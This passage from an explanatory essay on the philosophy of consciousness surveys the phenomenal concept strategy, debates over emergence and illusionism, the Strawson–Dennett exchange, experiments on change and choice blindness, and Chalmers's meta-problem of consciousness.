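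He also has a test for materialists. If you ask them whether Cicero could have existed without Tully, which is another name for the same man, they will not know what you mean. If you ask whether C-fibres could fire without any pain, they will probably say that it seems possible, even if their theory rules it out. Papineau infers that they do not fully believe their own theory. He includes himself, and compares the intuition that pain is something separate to his sense that the ground is not moving, which he still has despite knowing astronomy.

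His diagnosis may be correct, but it does not show that the identity is true. Chalmers can also ask his question without "gives rise to". When Clark objected to the phrase "arises from", Chalmers asked instead why certain physical systems are conscious. And people may find the identity hard to believe because nobody has shown how it could be true. Levine noted that when heat without molecular motion seems possible, we are imagining something else that affects our senses as heat does. We cannot explain away the apparent possibility of pain without C-fibre firing in the same way, because anything that felt just like pain would be pain.

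### A special way of thinking about pain

Many type-B materialists agree that the identity looks arbitrary, but they attribute this to how we think about our own states. Chalmers (2006) describes several versions of this idea, known as the phenomenal concept strategy, in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*.

One version compares "this feeling" to words like "now". A complete history of the universe, with a date for every event, would not tell you what time it is now. "Now" still refers to one of the dated moments, not to an extra one that the history leaves out, but it does so more directly than a date does. On this version, "this feeling" refers to a brain state in a similarly direct way, so you could know all about the brain and still not be able to tell which state "this feeling" refers to.

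Balog prefers another version. *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (Balog 2012) proposes, much as Levine did, that when you think "this pain", the pain is itself part of your thought. You pick it out by having it, not by describing its causes or effects. So no neuroscientist's description could match your concept of pain the way a description of H2O matches our concept of water. You couldn't deduce the pain from the description even if it described your pain.

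Papineau has a related explanation of why the identity seems false, which he calls the antipathetic fallacy. You often see or imagine something red when you think about the experience of seeing red, but not when you think about activity in part of the visual cortex. The second thought therefore seems to leave the experience out. However, a thought can refer to an experience without containing one.

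Pär Sundström objected in *Is the Mystery an Illusion?* that this predicts a sense of mystery in cases where there is none. Papineau discusses one example, the claim that seeing red is John's most salient current experience. Thinking of "seeing red" may call up the colour and "John's most salient current experience" may not, but nobody finds the claim hard to believe. Papineau suggests that people may quietly imagine red in both cases, and would like to see experiments on this.

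Chalmers argues that no version of the strategy can work. For any special feature the materialist says our concepts have, he asks whether a zombie would have it too.

- If we can conceive of a zombie without it, the physical facts do not explain why we have it. The materialist has replaced one gap with another.
- If any zombie would have it, it can't explain what we know about our feelings, because a zombie would have the feature without the knowledge.

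He illustrates the second case with Zombie Mary, a zombie in Mary's position. When she first sees red, she gains the ability to sort red things from green ones, and she can think "I am in this state now". But she does not learn what red looks like, because red does not look like anything to her.

Balog had argued earlier that a zombie's phrase "phenomenal consciousness" would refer to one of its brain states, so a zombie that called itself conscious would be telling the truth. Chalmers asks us to imagine two zombies arguing, one saying that they are conscious in more than a functional sense and the other denying it. Surely, he thinks, the one who denies it is right. Balog replies that his argument gives materialists no reason to abandon the phenomenal concept strategy beyond those in the original zombie argument. She also thinks that the strategy doesn't oblige dualists to change their minds.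 The debate continues. Carruthers and Veillet's *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy* defends the materialist side, Murillo-Lara's *Leaving the Dream Behind* (2023) objects to Chalmers's treatment of what zombies know, and Sasaki's *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy and the Master Argument* (2025) supports an illusionist response.

Balog seems right about the stalemate. If the strategy works, the identity would look arbitrary even if true, so that appearance is weak evidence against it. But Balog accepts that her explanation of why we can conceive of zombies is as compatible with dualism as with physicalism. The case for the identity still rests on simplicity and on pain's effects.

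Katalin Farkas tries to make the identity look less arbitrary. She takes Levine's question to be why C-fibre firing has *this* feel and no other, and argues in *Closing (or at least narrowing) the explanatory gap* that feelings naturally fit their functions. Pain feels unpleasant, which suits a state that makes us avoid injury. This is a good reason why a pinch should hurt and not feel like a warm bath. It is harder to see why red should look red and not green, if we could tell ripe fruit from leaves either way. And the fit between a feeling and its function doesn't explain why there is a feeling at all.

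### "It emerges from complexity"

Other people say that no single neuron feels pain, but that pain emerges when billions of them interact. This view differs from the identity theory. Clark explicitly denied that experience emerges from brain functions, because he thought it was identical with them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and artificial intelligence, attacked this use of the word in his essay *The Futility of Emergence*. He objects to giving "emergence" as the explanation. Everything larger than a quark emerges from something, so if we call a market crash emergent, we learn only that it isn't a quark. Learning that intelligence is emergent doesn't let us predict anything new about how minds behave. Yudkowsky suggests deleting "emergent" from a sentence, or replacing it with "magic", and checking whether you learn any less from the sentence. He accepts saying that one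 thing "emerges from" another if a specific model follows. For example, chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms, and quantum electrodynamics describes how.

Liquidity shows what "emergence" can mean. No single water molecule is liquid. But water molecules attract one another, and at room temperature they move fast enough to slide past their neighbours without flying apart. So the water in a cup flows and takes the shape of the cup, but most of it stays there, and this is what it means to be liquid. The same model predicts that cooling the water enough will lock the molecules in place and heating it enough will let them escape. Once a chemist has explained all this, nobody asks why the water is also liquid.

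Neuroscientists can hope to explain memory or the control of movement in this way, because large numbers of neurons do these things together. Chalmers argues that they cannot explain feeling this way. Physical theories describe structures and how they change, and however you combine them, "structure and function only ever adds up to more structure and function". A type-A materialist can answer that pain is a function too, so it emerges just as liquidity does. Anyone who thinks pain is more than a function cannot use this comparison. If they mean that a new property appears whenever neurons interact in the right way, they are proposing something like one of Chalmers's basic laws and should say what the law is.

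Complexity alone doesn't explain feeling either. The weather is complicated, but hurricanes presumably don't feel anything. If brains feel because they are complicated in a particular way, the theory needs to describe that way.

Defenders of the word "emergence" say that it has some content. *Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that an emergent property is one that a whole has and its parts lack. Calling consciousness emergent therefore rules out panpsychism, the view that even the smallest parts of matter have some kind of experience. *Is Emergence Magic?*, a LessWrong post from 2025, accuses Yudkowsky of attacking weak versions of the idea and ignoring its leading defenders. It recalls a reader who offered him superconductivity and ferromagnetism as perfect examples of emergence. Yudkowsky agreed that they were emergent, but said that non-superconductivity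 and non-ferromagnetism were too.

*My intellectual journey to (dis)solve the hard problem of consciousness* describes how its author thought at school that consciousness was simply emergent and therefore not very mysterious. Yudkowsky's essay persuaded him to avoid the word "emergent", but he now thinks it is fine to use it for a fuzzy part of our picture of the world, where we are trying to link two phenomena. That use is reasonable, and it means admitting that the link is still missing. *Consciousness, Emergence, and the Limits of Poetic Naturalism* argues that the link is also missing from the physicist Sean Carroll's account, which treats experience as a higher-level "way of talking" about physical processes. Nobody has yet explained how experience emerges in this sense.

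### "It is how the process feels from the inside"

A neuroscientist who examines your brain while someone pinches you will find neurons firing but no pain. One common response is that she is looking from the outside, and pain is how the firing feels from the inside. "From the inside" has to mean something like "to the person whose brain it is", because a surgeon who looks inside the skull will just find more neurons.

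On one reading this is true and not very mysterious. Your brain gets information about its own states by a route that nobody else can use. You can tell with your eyes closed that your arm is raised, and a doctor can see that it is, but there is only one arm. Similarly, you and the neuroscientist might learn about the same event in your nerves, you by being in pain and she from a scan. This would explain why she has to ask you whether it hurts, and why you know that it does without knowing anything about neurons. It is also unsurprising that studying your C-fibres does not hurt her, since it does not make her own fire.

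But a phone also monitors its own temperature, and few people think overheating feels like anything to the phone. So having information about your own states is not obviously enough for feeling. The phrase "how it *feels* from the inside" suggests that the brain has something the phone lacks, and the critic was asking about that extra thing.

Chalmers's question about zombies helps separate the two readings. If "having an inside" means keeping track of your own states, a zombie has one but feels no pain. If it means that things feel some way to you, a zombie doesn't have one, but then "brains have an inside" only repeats that brains feel and doesn't explain why they do, which is the question.

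A materialist can reply that the right kind of self-monitoring *is* feeling. But this is another identity claim, so the dispute about C-fibres applies to it too. An illusionist can say that the self-monitoring is real and makes us think there is a feel as well. Both are serious positions, but neither gets any support from the word "inside".

Metaphors about the inside can mislead critics as well. Chalmers writes that for Zombie Mary "all is dark inside". The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in *Reply to Jamie Wallace* (2009), thinks "dark inside" is not a very good metaphor. Being in a dark room feels like something, but a zombie is supposed to feel nothing.

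Clark has since developed a more ambitious account of why nobody finds feelings by looking at brains. In *Locating Consciousness*, Clark (2019) argues that experience supplies the terms in which we represent the world, so we should not expect to find it among the things in the world, just as a surveyor whose map shows lakes in blue ink will not find ink in the lakes. Clark now criticises physicalists who assume that experience is something objective. His account could explain why the neuroscientist finds only neurons, but it doesn't explain why representing the world in this way should feel like anything, since the surveyor's map represents lakes without feeling anything.

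### When one sentence is enough

If someone asks why Twain and Clemens never appeared in a room together, "They were the same man" is a complete answer. "Because that's what pain is" would be an equally complete answer to why C-fibres fire whenever people are in pain, provided it was true and the speaker had evidence for it.

Someone who says "pain is some brain process" usually cannot yet name the process. Neuroscientists would have to identify it and rule out others that occur at the same time. Levine's hydraulic aliens show that this may be difficult, because we cannot tell from correlations in human brains whether the aliens share the process. "It emerges" still needs a model like the one that explains liquidity. "It is how the process feels from the inside" still needs an account of how the brain represents its own states, and of why doing so amounts to feeling.

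The critic may still ask why this process hurts when it could have gone on without hurting. Papineau says that nothing remains to explain, rather than promising an answer later. He gives reasons why identities need no explanation and why people go on asking for one anyway, so others can argue against his position. Chalmers's best argument against it is that we can derive every other identity from more basic facts. Unless Block and Stalnaker are right that we cannot, Papineau has to accept that pain is an exception. He can say that this is better than denying that pain makes people pull their arms away.

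## The critics' case that feeling is the thing to be explained

Critics of deflationary replies say that feeling is one of the facts a theory has to explain, and that it is a mistake to treat feeling as something proposed to explain other facts. The history of Mercury's orbit illustrates the difference. Nineteenth-century astronomers found that the orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's laws allow, and the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier suggested that an unseen planet, Vulcan, was pulling on Mercury. Astronomers dropped Vulcan after Einstein explained the shift without it in 1915, but any theory still had to account for the shift, because they had observed it. Chalmers thinks that the hurting of a pinch is like the shift, and that Dennett treated the hurting like Vulcan when he asked for independent evidence of it.

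Chalmers also argues that feeling is a special case. When we observe things outside us, he says, we observe only their structure and function. If a stone had some further property that affected neither, we could never detect it and would have no reason to believe in it. But we do not learn about our own pains by observing them from outside, so he thinks that only here do we have access to something other than structure and function.

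People can be wrong about what the data are, though. The astronomers who drew canals on Mars thought they were recording what they saw, and illusionists think that people who report how a pinch feels are making the same kind of mistake. The dispute is over whether "it hurts" reports something real that a theory must explain, like the shift in Mercury's orbit, or a mistaken observation, like the canals.

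### People feel pain

Chalmers, in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2018), gives a very short argument against strong illusionism:

1. There are times when people are in pain and feel it.
2. Strong illusionism implies that nobody ever does.
3. So strong illusionism is false.

Chalmers compares this with an argument by the philosopher G. E. Moore, who claimed in 1939 to prove that there is an external world by holding up his two hands. Moore had argued in the same spirit twenty years earlier. Lemos, in *Two criticisms of the commonsense tradition*, quotes him replying to philosophers who doubted that we know such things: "This, after all, you know, really is a finger". On this view, we are surer that this is a finger than that all the premises of a sceptic's argument are true, so we can conclude that one of them is false even before we find out which. Chalmers likewise thinks it more obvious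 that people feel pain than that any of the philosophical views behind illusionism are true.

Philosophers disagree about what Moorean arguments can do. According to McPherson, in *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*, some think such an argument gives the sceptic a reason to change his mind, while others think it only helps the rest of us justify our belief that we have hands. A common complaint is that these arguments beg the question. Kammerer (2022), in *How can you be so sure?*, makes this complaint about the argument from pain and says its defenders cannot claim the kind of support its first premise needs.

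Chalmers imagines an exchange between an illusionist and a realist. The illusionist says that the realist is assuming what he has to prove. The realist answers that it was obvious, before anyone took up a philosophical position, that people feel pain. The illusionist agrees that it is obvious, but says that obvious claims can be false and that his theory predicts people will find this one obvious. The realist accepts the prediction, but says that his evidence is that people feel pain, not that he finds it obvious. Chalmers admits that the illusionist has the more interesting lines and that the realist seems to be stamping his foot, but he still thinks the realist is right.

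The argument is weaker than Moore's in one respect. A sceptic about hands usually says only that you could be dreaming, and offers no evidence that you are. Illusionists offer as evidence how badly feelings fit with the rest of science, and they describe brain mechanisms that would make us believe in feelings even if we had none.

Some illusionists reject the second premise instead. Frankish, for example, accepts that people have toothaches and denies only that toothaches have a special inner quality. An illusionist may say that we feel pain in a functional sense, because we register an injury and want it to stop, but not in the phenomenal sense. Chalmers replies that the phenomenal sense is the one in which we obviously feel pain. He would rather illusionists denied outright that anyone feels pain, as he thinks Dennett did in "Why You Can't Make a Computer that Feels Pain" (1978). Once they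 admit that people really feel it, they have to explain why the brain processes come with the feeling, which is the hard problem. Showing that pain is not private, intrinsic or non-physical does not help them, because it leaves unexplained why pain hurts.

This argument works against anyone who says that pinches do not hurt. It is less clear that it works against someone who says that they do hurt, but that the hurting consists of functions and there is no further feeling to explain. Chalmers still counts such a person as a strong illusionist, because he thinks that our ordinary concept of feeling is not the concept of a function. That may be true, but it is not as obvious as the premise that pinches hurt. Someone who has just been pinched is sure that it hurts, but may have no idea whether the hurting is anything more than the alarm, the distraction and the wish for it to stop.

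### Strawson and Dennett

In 2018 the philosopher Galen Strawson put the critics' case far more angrily in *The Consciousness Deniers*, an essay for The New York Review of Books. He called the denial of conscious experience "the silliest claim ever made". He counts behaviourists, functionalists and Dennett among the deniers. Most of them say they believe in consciousness, but Strawson thinks they use the word for something that leaves out how experiences feel.

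Some people say that they are only reducing consciousness to behaviour or functions, not denying it. Strawson agrees that reducing a thing to something else does not normally abolish it, since chemists do not deny that there are chemical reactions when they explain them by physics. But he argues that the theory that consciousness is just behaviour does deny consciousness, as would a theory that it is just pizza. The pizza theory formally allows that consciousness exists, because pizza exists, but it still amounts to a denial, because we know what experience is like and we know that it is not just pizza. He admits that this begs the question, and says that begging the question is sometimes the right response.

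The comparison is unfair to functionalists in one way. Pain does make people pull away, complain and lose sleep, whereas nobody has any reason to think that pain is pizza. A functionalist starts from these effects and proposes that they are all there is to pain. To show that she is wrong, Strawson needs to say what she has left out, and he can only point to the pain.

Strawson rejects dualism. He thinks it beyond reasonable doubt that experience is wholly a matter of what goes on in the brain. He argues that physics describes matter only by numbers and equations and does not tell us what matter is like in itself, so nothing in physics shows that brain activity cannot be felt. Strawson says that the deniers, though they oppose Descartes, agree with him that we know enough about matter to be sure it cannot have experiences. From this, Descartes concluded that minds are not physical, while the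 deniers conclude that there is no experience.

Strawson's harshest charge is that if Dennett is right, no one has ever really suffered from disease, famine or torture, and no one has ever caused anyone else pain.

Dennett replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that this misrepresented him. Of course consciousness exists, he wrote, but "it just isn't what most people think it is". He denied only Strawson's claim that it involves direct acquaintance with special properties of experience, and he called belief in this acquaintance a philosopher's illusion. He wanted people to rule out ordinary explanations of consciousness before considering extraordinary ones, just as we advise them to do before they conclude that a magician sawing a lady in half is doing real magic. He complained that Strawson would not admit that he might be mistaken. Dennett gave the example of people with cancer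 who think they know something fundamental about the disease because they have it. They do know how it seems to them, but he did not think this knowledge should compete with research.

The remark about cancer is a good answer to Strawson's claim that we know something about the essential nature of experience just by having it, because nobody learns what a tumour is by having one. But the patient does not need to know what her pain is to know that she is in pain, and Strawson's main complaint is that Dennett denies this. The remark about magic is less relevant, since Strawson also thinks that experience is physical.

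Strawson answered mostly by quoting Dennett. In *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett describes a zombie as a being that behaves just like a person but is not conscious, and then writes of zombies, "They're not just possible, they're actual. We're all zombies." Dennett adds in a footnote that it would be desperately dishonest to quote this out of context, and Strawson tried to supply the context. In 2007 Dennett wrote that if materialism is true there are "no real seemings", and that our judgments are about qualia only in the sense that novels are about their characters. Strawson concluded that when Dennett says consciousness exists, he means something that even a zombie has.

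Dennett and Strawson both apply the word "consciousness" to episodes such as headaches and the sight of Times Square at night, but they mean different things by it. Dennett counts an episode as conscious because of the information it carries and what it does, while Strawson counts it as conscious because of how it feels. For Strawson, a thing that did everything a person does without feeling anything would not be conscious. When Dennett says that people suffer, he means that they are in states that do what suffering does, and Strawson takes this to mean that they do not suffer. Dennett could fairly answer that he is talking about the thing that keeps patients awake and makes them beg for morphine, and that Strawson has no way to show that anything is missing from Dennett's account.

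Shenker (2020), in *Denialism*, thinks that Strawson has misread his opponents. On her reading, the deniers claim that what people say about their own minds is unreliable evidence of what is going on there, and make no claim about whether experience exists. This fits Dennett's letter, in which he says that we have no "immunity to error". It does not fit everything Strawson quotes, such as a 2013 podcast in which Dennett says that subjectivity, as an extra something that distinguishes us from zombies, is an illusion. Her reading also raises the question of how badly wrong people can be about their own experience, which psychologists can investigate.

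### What people fail to notice

Most people would say that they see colour across their whole field of view. Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020) tested this with virtual reality in *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*. According to Science News Explores' *You don't see as much color as you think*, 160 college students looked around realistic scenes in headsets that tracked their eyes. The experimenters kept the colour wherever a student was looking and turned the rest of the scene grey. The vast majority never noticed when 70 per cent of the scene was grey, and almost a third did not notice when only 5 per cent still had colour.

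In a related experiment with photographs, Cohen and Jordan Rubenstein changed the colours everywhere except in a small patch at the centre. Discover's *How Much Color Do We Really See?* reports that some of the altered pictures had lost their colour, while others had strange colours, such as a red swimming pool. The change was missed by 75 per cent of people when they were looking for faces in the central patch, and by 40 per cent when they only had to say whether the scene was indoors or outdoors.

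It is hard to say exactly what these people got wrong. Perhaps they wrongly believed that the edges of their visual experience were in colour. Or perhaps their brains filled in the missing colour, so that the scene still looked colourful to them and they were wrong about the screen but not about their experience.

Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*, had 12 people study five scenes in virtual reality. Before the test, six of them saw a neighbouring part of a scene they had studied, and the other six saw a plain grey image. All 12 then turned their heads towards a view that had colour only in a circle at the centre. Two of the six who had seen the familiar scene noticed the missing colour, and none of the others did. If memory only filled in the missing colour, you would expect the familiar scene to make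 the loss harder to notice. The researchers suggest that memory also creates expectations, so people notice when a view doesn't match them. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

People are not always deluded about their peripheral vision. Hawkins, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision*, asked people to judge how varied the colours were in parts of a display they were paying little attention to. People did worse in peripheral vision, but their answers about how confident they were showed that they knew it.

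Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) found a stranger kind of error, which they called choice blindness. The experimenter showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the trials he used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had *not* chosen, then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed the swap at once in only 13 per cent of these trials. Including the swaps they mentioned later, they detected no more than about a quarter. Many gave reasons that could not have been the real ones. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had picked was not wearing any.

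In 2010 Hall, Johansson and colleagues repeated the trick in a supermarket with 180 shoppers, using jam and tea. A shopper tasted two jams and chose one, then tasted a spoonful secretly taken from the other jar and explained the choice. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and only about half when the flavours were as different as cinnamon apple and bitter grapefruit. These shoppers often missed a change in taste within a minute, whereas Dennett's coffee tasters could not tell whether a taste had changed over six years.

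Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin (1998) ran the best-known experiment on change blindness, the failure to notice large changes in what one sees. An experimenter asked pedestrians on a university campus for directions. While they talked, two men carrying a door walked between them, and the experimenter changed places with one of the men, who carried on the conversation. Of 15 pedestrians, 8 did not notice that they were talking to someone else. In a second version, with both experimenters dressed as builders, 8 of 12 did not notice.

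The pedestrians were wrong about the world more than about their experience. They presumably saw the second man but did not remember the first well enough to compare the two. The people who defended choices they had not made were wrong about their reasons and about what they had preferred a moment before, but they could describe the face in front of them. The people who missed the grey surroundings come closest to being wrong about how things looked to them at that moment, but they were still right that they were seeing something.

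Chalmers accepts errors of this kind. He thinks visual experience seems fully detailed all the way across, that this is an illusion, and that some form of weak illusionism is therefore almost certainly true. He even uses the example to defend his opponents against the objection that an illusion must itself be felt. Someone can falsely believe that he sees colour at the edges of his vision without having any experience of colour there, so his illusion can just be a false judgment. A strong illusionist says that all our beliefs about how things feel are false judgments of this kind.

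Errors in some of our beliefs about our own experience give us little reason to doubt all of them. An accountant who makes mistakes in long columns of figures has good reason to check her totals, but very little reason to doubt that two and two make four. Judging the colour at the edge of your vision while you look around a busy scene is like adding up a long column, while judging that a hard pinch hurts is much more like adding two and two. The experimenters also found the errors by comparing what people said with a photograph, a jar or a grey screen, and no similar comparison is available to show that a pinch did not hurt.

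The experiments are a bigger problem for Strawson's view, since he wrote of experience that "the having is the knowing". If people can be wrong about whether most of their visual field has colour, having an experience does not guarantee knowing what it is like. The experiments also weaken any argument that relies on obviousness alone, since most people find it obvious that they see colour everywhere.

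### Why the denial sounds absurd

Kammerer separates two ways of being wrong about an experience. In an example he takes from the philosophers Christopher Hill and Derk Pereboom, someone tells a blindfolded student who is about to join a fraternity that a razor is going to cut his throat. The student feels something on his neck and thinks he is in pain, then realises that he is only feeling the cold of an icicle. This mistake is easy to understand. It is much harder to imagine that everything seemed to him exactly as if he were in pain, yet he was never in pain. Illusionists say that this second kind of error happens every time someone seems to feel something.

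Most people find this harder to accept than the idea that they have no hands. Kammerer is sure that he has two hands, but he can easily imagine that he is hallucinating them. When he tries to imagine that he only seems to be having an experience of red, he gets stuck. He thinks that illusionists have to explain this, and has himself tried to do so with a theory of mind that we are born with. In an early version, the theory simply says that a misleading experience affects us exactly as an accurate one would. Kammerer (2019), in *The illusion of conscious experience*, worried that this might look arbitrary, and derived it from something more general. The inborn theory now has four principles:

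1. Things can appear to people, either correctly or incorrectly.
2. They appear because something happens inside the person. These inner happenings are experiences.
3. An inner happening makes a thing appear by resembling it more closely than any other inner happening would.
4. An experience of a thing is the inner happening that makes it appear.

Suppose Julie seems to see a red rose. According to the theory, something is happening inside her that resembles a red rose in front of her more closely than anything else that could happen inside her. There may be no rose, so the theory allows for hallucinations. Now suppose it seems to Julie that she is having an *experience* of a red rose. Something must be happening inside her that resembles that experience as closely as possible. Nothing resembles the experience more closely than the experience itself, so she must be having one. On this theory,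 nobody can seem to have an experience without having it. It also follows that whenever Julie has the experience, it seems to her that she has it.

Kammerer thinks the third principle is false, because nothing in the brain makes things appear to us by resembling them. Illusionists can avoid the contradiction by using another notion of appearance, in which something appears to you if you are briefly disposed to believe in it and your other beliefs cannot remove the disposition. It is then consistent to say that you seem to be in pain but are not. The claim remains hard to believe because you still have the disposition.

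He presents this as a possible explanation and offers no direct evidence that we are born with such a theory, but he does make the idea less surprising. Philosophers since Aristotle have thought that experiences resemble their objects, and psychologists have found that our untaught ideas about physics are also mistaken, such as the idea that a moving object contains a kind of force that keeps it going.

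One good answer available to critics is Schwitzgebel's point that refuting a false theory of experience does not show that there are no experiences. Kammerer concludes that nothing is phenomenally conscious because he takes the term to apply only to things that fit all four principles. He acknowledges that a weak illusionist could accept his account of the inborn theory and still say that phenomenal consciousness exists without fitting it. The critic can likewise say that the hurting of a pinch exists without fitting the theory.

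The other answer is that explaining why people reject a claim gives nobody a reason to accept it. Kammerer says in *Can you believe it?* that if there are good independent reasons to accept illusionism, its implausibility should not count against it, because illusionists can predict that people will find it implausible. Critics may doubt that there are such reasons. The main reason illusionists give is that feelings fit badly with physics, and those who think that pain is a brain process do not accept this.

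The critic also thinks the illusionist has left out a piece of evidence, the pain itself. She is like someone who is awake and says so. A dreamer may say the same thing just as confidently, but that does not show that nobody ever knows they are awake. Similarly, if pinches hurt, someone who has been pinched has evidence against illusionism, even if a being with no feelings would say the same words. But she has this evidence only if pinches do hurt, and an illusionist who doubts that she has it will not change his mind when she mentions it again.

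Chalmers thinks neither side has a satisfactory answer to the charge of absurdity. He wants illusionists to explain how a mind with no feelings could be *like this*, which would take more than an account of what people say and believe. Realists have to show that feelings are involved in producing our conviction that we have them. If brain mechanisms would have produced the conviction without feelings, it seems to be true only by luck.

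## Whether explaining our talk of feeling leaves anything over

When someone pinches you, you may say "that hurt", and you may add that you can't see how firing nerves could explain the hurting. Neurons control the lips, tongue and lungs you use to make both remarks, so a neuroscientist could in principle find out why you made them, just as she could find out why you said it was raining. Illusionists think this would leave nothing about feeling to explain, while their critics think it would not even begin to explain the hurting.

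### The meta-problem

Chalmers calls the problem of explaining why people think there is a hard problem the meta-problem of consciousness. It covers remarks such as "I can't see how consciousness could be physical". It does not strictly cover "I am in pain", which expresses no puzzlement, though someone should explain that remark too. He is less interested in the words than in the tendency to judge that feeling is puzzling, which he calls a problem intuition. The main problem intuitions are these:

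- Feeling is hard to explain, and an account of what the brain does would not explain it.
- Feeling is not physical, or is one of the basic ingredients of the world.
- Having an experience tells you something that you could not learn in any other way, and it is hard to know what other people or bats experience.
- Someone could be physically just like you and feel nothing, or could see green where you see red.

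Chalmers counts the meta-problem, the problem of explaining why people judge and say that feeling is hard to explain, as an easy problem, because judging and talking are functions. Finding the mechanism that produces these judgments and statements would explain them. He adds the condition that the explanation must not mention feeling. It would not help to learn that people think feeling is hard to explain because they have noticed that it is.

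Even a dualist may be able to meet this condition. Chalmers imagines non-physical feelings that carry out some computation and so affect the brain. A scientist could use that computation to explain what people say without mentioning that feelings carry it out, just as programmers explain a program without mentioning transistors.

Chalmers distinguishes two claims about what explaining our talk of feeling would do to the hard problem. The strong claim, which illusionists typically make, is that it would solve or dissolve the problem. The weak claim, which Chalmers makes, is that the hard problem would remain, but we would know more about what an answer could look like. He expects that whatever gives rise to feeling also does much to make us talk about it, since it would be very strange if we talked about our pains for reasons that had almost nothing to do with them. Papineau was glad that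 Chalmers had come round to seeing our intuitions about consciousness as the key to the subject, though Chalmers had proposed a test for theories of consciousness along these lines as early as 1990.

A theory of consciousness can be tested by asking how its proposed basis for feeling helps to produce our talk about feeling. Integrated information theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, holds that a system is conscious if it integrates information in a particular way. The theory implies that a simulation with no integrated information could behave exactly as you do and say everything you say, so it is hard to see how integration could be the reason you say it. Global workspace theory does better, because people can probably report only information that is available throughout the brain. That explains why you can say that a pinch hurt, but it doesn't explain why you find the pain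 puzzling.

Type-A materialists who think that "pain" means a state with certain functions also do badly on this test. In 1970 the philosopher Thomas Nagel objected that a theory of this kind made it a mystery why anyone had ever worried about other minds. If "she is in pain" meant only that she was in a state that made her pull away and complain, few people would worry about whether anyone else was ever in pain. Similarly, nobody would find the hard problem more troubling than the easy ones. The type-A materialist can answer that something misleads us about our own concepts, but then she has to say what it is, and so takes on the illusionists' task.

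### How far the explanations get

Graziano's attention schema and Schwarz's sensor propositions are two attempts to explain our talk of feeling, and Chalmers reviews about a dozen ideas. He often asks whether a proposal would also make beliefs seem mysterious. You can tell that you believe Canberra is in Australia without looking at your brain, and you would have little to say if asked how you know that you believe it. Yet hardly anyone is as puzzled about how a brain could hold this belief as about how it could feel pain.

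In 1968 the philosopher David Armstrong compared us to the audience at a stage trick in which a cloth hides a woman's head and she seems to have no head. He suggested that we similarly go from not noticing that pain is a brain process to thinking we notice that it isn't one. But people do not usually make this mistake. If a tall man blocks your view of a woman's head, she does not look headless. You also don't notice that your belief about Canberra is a brain process, yet that belief does not seem to be something beyond physics.

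Chalmers finds a comparison with colour more promising. Your visual system cannot detect the physics of a tomato's surface, but it needs a quick way to mark which surfaces are alike. It may do this by representing tomatoes as having a simple quality, redness, even if no surface has such a quality. The brain could mark its own states in the same way, and we would then believe that pain has a simple quality that physics leaves out. This might also explain why beliefs seem different from pain. A belief is about some state of affairs, such as where Canberra is, and the brain can tell states of affairs apart without a new range of qualities.

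People can accept that tomatoes lack this simple redness far more easily than they can accept anything similar about pain, so the comparison has the same weakness that Kammerer found in comparisons with visual illusions. Chalmers adds that the brain may represent itself as directly aware of these qualities, although its real relations to things are complicated and causal. That may be why pain seems so directly present. He admits that this account is in some respects closer to a fuller description of what needs explaining than to an explanation.

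In *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) look for the explanation in people's relations with one another. They start from a 2019 proposal by the philosopher Andy Clark and colleagues that the brain infers the causes of its sensory signals and reaches some conclusions, such as "red" or "pain", with very high confidence. It holds these conclusions fixed while it considers different explanations of them, such as that there is a fountain ahead or that this is a dream. On this view, people therefore come to believe in inner qualities that stay the same whatever the world is like. Fernando and colleagues object that this does not explain why anyone began to talk about such qualities.

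Fernando and colleagues answer that humans want to be understood. Chimpanzees can opt out of a memory test when they are unsure, but there is no sign that they invent signals to convey what being unsure is like. Humans invent words, pictures and music to share their experiences, but these never convey enough. By one estimate, the optic nerve carries about ten million bits of information a second. An adult reads about four words a second, which Fernando and colleagues put at 190 bits, roughly fifty thousand times less. However carefully you describe a sunset, you leave most of it out, and because you badly want to get it across, no explanation of what it was like satisfies you.

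This is a plausible account of why experiences seem impossible to describe, but it is less good at explaining why they seem impossible to explain physically. A map leaves out most of a coastline's detail, and a sailor may badly want to convey the rest, but nobody concludes that physics can't explain coastlines. Pain is also an awkward case for this account, because a patient can often tell a doctor all she needs to know by saying "it hurts, just here", and this doesn't make pain any less puzzling.

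Fernando and colleagues have so far modelled something much simpler than talk about feeling. In their simulations, agents rewarded for influencing one another and for letting others influence them preferred each other's company to that of inanimate objects. They acknowledge that explaining why people keep asking about the gap neither proves nor disproves that there is one.

### The same words for the same reasons

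The most demanding standard for success comes from a LessWrong discussion, *I Really Don't Understand Eliezer Yudkowsky's Position on Consciousness*. A commenter called Nate, apparently Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares, set out what he took Yudkowsky's view to be. He advised people to begin by listing what people say about consciousness, because those remarks are observable facts whatever the word means. He advised against beginning with what consciousness is, since the word may turn out to stand for a confusion. His list includes schoolchildren who wonder whether their green is your blue, Chalmers on zombies, and Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who follows rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding any of it.

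On this view, someone who understands consciousness should be able to show how to build a system that produces the remarks on the list "for the same cognitive reasons" as people do. She should be able to point to its parts and explain how it would come up with the Chinese Room for Searle's reasons from one starting point, and with the story of Mary from another. The commenter compared her to someone who opens the back of a watch and sees some of the gears. If she can work out an arrangement that fits those gears and would move the hands exactly as they do move, she can be fairly confident, even before taking the watch apart, that she understands it.

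Another reader asked whether this standard was too strict, since people can have experiences and describe them without wondering whether they are conscious. The commenter replied that the standard applied to explanations, and that a creature could be conscious without meeting it.

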